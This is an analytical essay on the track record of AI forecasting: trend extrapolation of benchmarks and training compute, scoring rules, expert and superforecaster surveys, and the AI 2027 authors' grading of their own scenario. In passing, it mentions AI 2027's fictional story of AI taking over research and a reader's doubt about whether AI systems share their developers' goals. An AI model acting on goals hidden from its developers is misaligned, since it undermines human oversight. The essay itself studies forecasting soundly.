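### Forecasts of test scores

Scores on a single test are harder to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, equal gains in ability might raise a score from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and 95%. A forecast made near the top will almost always be close, but only because the score can't rise much further.

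*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) backtested several ways to predict how well AI agents would do on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. One method predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its test score from that rating. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, and it rises when they prefer the model's answer. The method came second in the backtest, but the researchers chose it for their forecasts because developers no longer published the training compute of most leading models, while almost all publicly available models had a rating.

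Such a forecast also depends on which tools an agent has and how long it can run. For the programming and hacking tests, the researchers gave each model a few simple tools and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. If a company gives the same model better tools, the model may exceed the forecast even if the forecast was right about the trend in the models themselves.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the upper limit of scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for different amounts of training compute. A simple S-shaped curve and a more flexible one gave largely similar results for leading models, so the shape of the curve seems to matter little where compute figures exist. This check left out models with unknown compute.

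Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests also often last less than two years. A forecaster may therefore have only one or two yearly changes to work with. Trends are least reliable when the record is that short, according to Farmer and Lafond's formula.

### Compute compared with ability

The size of the largest training run followed its trend closely up to mid-2025. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and fourfold annual growth from its release would give a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which came out that month, took about that much. Growth of 2.8 times a year, the rate implied by Cotra's and Davidson's models, would give less than half as much. The test is only partly independent, because researchers estimated the fourfold rate partly from the same years.

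Since then, nobody outside the companies has been able to check whether the trend has continued. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run should have reached 10^27 FLOP in early 2026, but that spring the largest run of known size was still Grok 4's. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have kept larger runs secret.

Other figures from earlier in the chain give a sense of how far different trends have missed:

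| Quantity | Trend forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power of American AI data centres, end of 2025 | 6.5 GW | More than 7 GW |
| Growth in quarterly AI chip sales over two years | 10.9-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, September 2026 | 161 | 167 |

The power forecast comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study. For chip sales, the table compares Epoch AI's earlier growth estimate of 3.3 times a year with its later estimate of 2.5 times. The index forecast extends the average gain of about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It missed by 6 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 17. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, so new tests can change earlier scores.

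Power trends probably extrapolate best over a year or two because companies order equipment and grid connections well in advance. Chip sales can change faster when a new product arrives or customers rush to buy. Measures of ability have at least kept rising, as the trends predicted, but new training methods can change how fast they rise without an advance sign in the hardware figures.

A mistake in the growth rate causes larger forecast errors for more distant milestones. The 207-day trend implied that AI systems would reach Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in March 2027, 13 months later than they did. The same trend implies a one-month horizon in May 2029, about two years later than the pace METR reported in November 2026 would imply.

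## Testing expert judgement and scenarios against events

Many questions about AI, such as whether OpenAI would pause its training in 2026, have no past trend to extend. Forecasters have to use judgement to answer them, and usually give the answer as a probability. A single result rarely proves a probability wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But researchers can score many forecasts against what happened and compare the people who made them.

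### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − result)²

If an event happens, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 40% forecast gets (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the same two forecasts score 2.30 and 0.92.

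The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore distinguishes better between forecasts of rare events, though one bad mistake can outweigh dozens of good forecasts.

Both scores reward honesty, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the event. If a forecaster thinks the chance is q but publishes p, the Brier score she should expect is

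q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, so she does best by making the first one zero and publishing what she believes.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another gives a 90% chance to 50 of the events, 45 of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, five of which happen. She is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

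Scoring a forecast requires agreement on what happened. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was rated "mostly false", though AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. Even a specific question can turn out to be unclear. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits an earlier prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster decided in the summer that this was wrong, then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

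### Distant dates and nearer questions

For more than fifty years, experts have been guessing when human-level AI will arrive. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied. Their median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

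The first of those dates passed without such a machine, which gives a 10% forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But forecasts of 1% or 5% would also have scored well, and one event isn't enough to tell which probability was right.

When asked in the same survey which research approaches would contribute most, with several choices allowed, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Most of the progress since then has come from combining the last three. The experts' dates may therefore still prove reasonable, even though as a group they did not single out the path AI took.

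Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' answers could not be distinguished from those of non-experts. Questions about the next year or two are a fairer test of expert judgement, because forecasters soon get results they can learn from.

Early forecasts were poor. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on standard tests a year later. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, but the result was 67.5%.

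The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, and the logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 2.5. On three test-score questions, the experts also gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

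The institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions, which covered several subjects besides AI. Knowing the field helped with the AI questions in particular, but neither group expected what happened.

The institute now surveys a standing panel, LEAP, several times a year. It has said that recent test results suggest the panel's median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panellists expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Under a demanding definition of AGI, and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

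Changes to a forecast can show how well a forecaster uses evidence before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now, so revisions by someone who uses evidence well ought to go in both directions. For years, revisions mostly moved dates earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date moved 13 years earlier. This suggests that people had been reacting too slowly to the evidence.

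More recently, Metaculus dates have moved both ways. The 2025 forecast of five years implied a date of about 2030, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that the median was 2033 by February 2026. By late July, the date in Metaculus's list of questions was October 2032. One would expect people responding to news to move their forecasts slightly in both directions, though the forecasts could still be wrong by decades.

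### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, where AI takes over the coding and then the research. They aimed for predictive accuracy, but the story describes only one of many possible futures. When it came out in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

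In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared the first nine months with events and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. This does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true. A pace of 100% means that a measure rose as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means that it rose half as fast. In the story, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that pace:

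start: 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027

end: 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

The group then moved these dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, and most of those were on pace. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%. The authors preferred this method because they are less sure what a given amount of compute can achieve than how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, but at 84% the leap would begin in about May 2027, seven months earlier.

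The group also had to decide whether to compare reality with its forecasting model or with the graph it had published, which contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model, which makes the forecast look almost perfect, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph, which makes progress look a third slower than predicted.

The grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, has a similar problem. AI Futures Project estimated the scenario's starting value, then lowered it after METR found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. By the end of 2025, uplift had reached the level originally estimated for the start of that year. Replying to a review by the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the resulting pace of only 17% came mostly from the lowered estimate, and much less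 from slow growth. He or she also noted that the 80% grade for business results averaged revenue, which had run ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which had lagged behind.

Grading the story's descriptions of events takes even more judgement. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found most of them on pace, but acknowledged that some were easy, including several that were already true when the story was published. It also reported a clear miss, as the story put the leading American companies three to nine months apart and they were at most two months apart. A reader of the forum copy objected that nobody can grade the claims about whether AI systems share their developers' goals until something goes badly wrong.

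In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Not all of the increase was due to faster progress, because the update also dropped the predictions for mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 compute. One of the worst misses was the scenario's prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it reached only 74.5%. Dropping the test scores would have raised the estimate, while dropping the compute predictions, which had done well, would have lowered it.

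Uplift was still far behind the other measures in August, but by November it was apparently ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's November study of Anthropic to calculate that it was five months ahead. Such a large change in three months probably reflects new evidence as well as faster progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled was also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

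The forecasters have also changed their own dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all the group's forecasters expected a system better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given that only an even chance of happening before 2029.

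These forecasters deserve credit for publishing their predictions, calculations and mistakes, since most people who make claims about AI do none of this. But people who grade their own work choose the measures, the baselines and the treatment of doubtful cases after seeing the results. The treatment of doubtful cases can change the score a great deal. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded its ten forecasts from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. The report advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Having outsiders grade the forecasts by rules fixed at publication would remove much of this freedom.

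### Technical questions and political ones

If trends in compute largely determine the future of AI, forecasters should do better on technical questions than on questions about what companies, voters and governments will do. Testing this requires the same people to answer both kinds of question.

The best comparison of forecasts with events so far comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It gives the results of a survey that asked 421 people around the end of 2024 what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Most participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

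| Question | Value when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
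| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the technical forecasts were almost exact, whereas the revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. However, a test score has an upper limit, which keeps errors small, and revenue does not. It is fairer to compare how much of the change people predicted, and by that measure they did better on revenue. They predicted 66% of its growth, on a logarithmic scale, and 57% of the rise in the Cybench score. The survey also gave them an outdated revenue figure. Someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion.

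The forecast of public concern was much worse. It was more than three times too high, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by less than a third.

Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

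*AI 2027* shows a similar division. Its authors thought the chapter on coding in early 2026 was very accurate. The next chapter, in which China brings its AI companies together into one national effort, had not come true by August. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, although they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure of it. Kokotajlo had also published a scenario in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*.) One of the misses the post lists is a predicted rise in AI propaganda that never came.

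People who follow AI closely seem to expect the public and governments to react sooner than they do. In at least one case the reverse happened, when the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, which Kokotajlo had not expected until mid-2024. These records also overlap, because the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of the survey, and the survey's questions reflect the same concerns as the project's scenario.

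The evidence is too limited to show that technical questions are generally easier to forecast. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's participants made large errors on purely technical questions, and in 2025 the revenue forecast was no worse than the hacking forecast. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on AI's wider effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, and better data might narrow the gap. A proper test would give the same people dozens of questions of each kind on the same day and compare every answer with a simple baseline.

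Good short-term forecasts may not show who is right about the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean.

### Scenarios, games and branches

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has 15 steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to imagine but less likely to be true. Lifland says in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific path is valuable even if that path is unlikely, because it produces definite hypotheses.

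That is a good reason to write scenarios, but it makes grading one as a whole pointless. Kokotajlo and colleagues graded the parts of their scenario instead, but the parts are not independent. If AI progresses slowly, most of the predicted events will be late together, so 15 results may amount to only three or four separate pieces of evidence. Measuring the pace of events helps because a scenario can predict the right events in the right order but have them happen too fast.

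Planners who think many futures are possible usually write several scenarios. These are easier to test if they are mutually exclusive and each has a probability. With four scenarios, someone who knows nothing would give each 25% and get a logarithmic score of 1.39 whichever occurred. Lower scores are better, so giving the correct scenario 40% would improve the score to 0.92, while giving it 10% would worsen it to 2.30. Without probabilities, authors can avoid being proved wrong by adding scenarios until one fits.

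Jedlička wants scenarios to leave more room for single events that reverse a trend, because laws and trends mostly capture what can be measured in the near term. History supports him, but scenario writers deserve credit for predicting a turning point only if they named it and its approximate date beforehand, since it is always safe to say that history is full of surprises.

Policy games are another way to explore decisions. Players act as officials and company executives, receive news of, say, a dangerous new model, and choose what to do. This can reveal reactions the organisers had not thought of, though players don't face the real consequences of their choices. Each game follows only one path, but repeated games could yield a testable forecast. If 14 of 20 groups starting from the same position chose to pause training, the organisers could publish a 70% forecast that a real company would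 do so and score it when the situation arose. *AI 2027* drew on such games, but its grades cover the story as a whole and can't show whether the games improved it.

Forecasts that depend on a decision are harder to check. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down, and events can follow only one of them. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by 2028 if Congress does nothing, and 35% if it requires companies to wait before using new models for research. If Congress does nothing, researchers can score only the first forecast. They can't observe what would have happened under the law, so they can't check the estimated 15-percentage-point difference, which is what legislators most wanted to know.

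Even when the condition is met, the comparison can mislead. Congress might pass such a law only after a frightening jump in AI's abilities, so automated research would tend to arrive early in the cases where the law existed, even if the law delayed it. One remedy is to study decisions that many authorities make separately, such as whether to allow data centres, and to compare places that were similar before the decision.

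Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This clarifies what the dates describe but makes them harder to test. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and within three weeks Anthropic had announced a training delay. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, anyone judging the forecast will first have to decide whether the slowdowns were large enough to break that assumption.

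Indicators chosen in advance can reduce this problem. People who disagree about the future can look for something that their scenarios imply will differ soon, then agree on how to measure it, who will measure it and what result would count against each side. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs that AGI may come sooner than many people assume: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

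Both signs need more detail before they can settle an argument. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI systems would reach a two-week horizon around the start of 2027, but they would still fail half the tasks of that length. On a company's own tasks, the same point might come about 15 months later. Two people could agree on the first sign and still disagree for over a year about whether it had appeared. The second sign depends on how one counts research, and companies own most of the relevant records.

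### Forecasts as planning tools

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, and to spend less effort agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. The RAND review recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and not covered by existing plans, including some in which AGI arrives very soon.

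RAND's advice is most useful for cheap preparations and for ones that help in several different futures. If a plan costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, it is worth paying for when the chance of needing it is above 1%. Officials who believe the chance is 5% and officials who believe it is 40% should therefore both fund it. If the plan costs $200 million, it is worthwhile only above 20%, so they would have to debate the probability.

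The review also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, before the effects are widespread. Help for workers can begin once there are signs of job losses or changes in productivity. Research funding can continue whatever dates people forecast. Two officials who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different aims, budgets and attitudes to risk.

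To make forecasts more useful for such choices, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how the outcome would change under different policies. This is the right question for a legislator, but the resulting forecasts are the hardest kind to score. They also think forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

Their ratings of the available evidence decline from inputs to effects. They consider trends in compute and investment highly robust, scaling laws moderately so, and specific dates and economic forecasts weak. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, and do not directly measure accuracy. The general movement towards earlier dates also gets a high rating, which seems generous when the same new AI systems influence surveys, forecasting sites and models.

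Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and the review acknowledges that if they are right, much of the preparation it recommends would come too late. Governments can write a contingency plan or agree on an indicator in a few months, but a new institution for testing forecasts would need years to build a track record.
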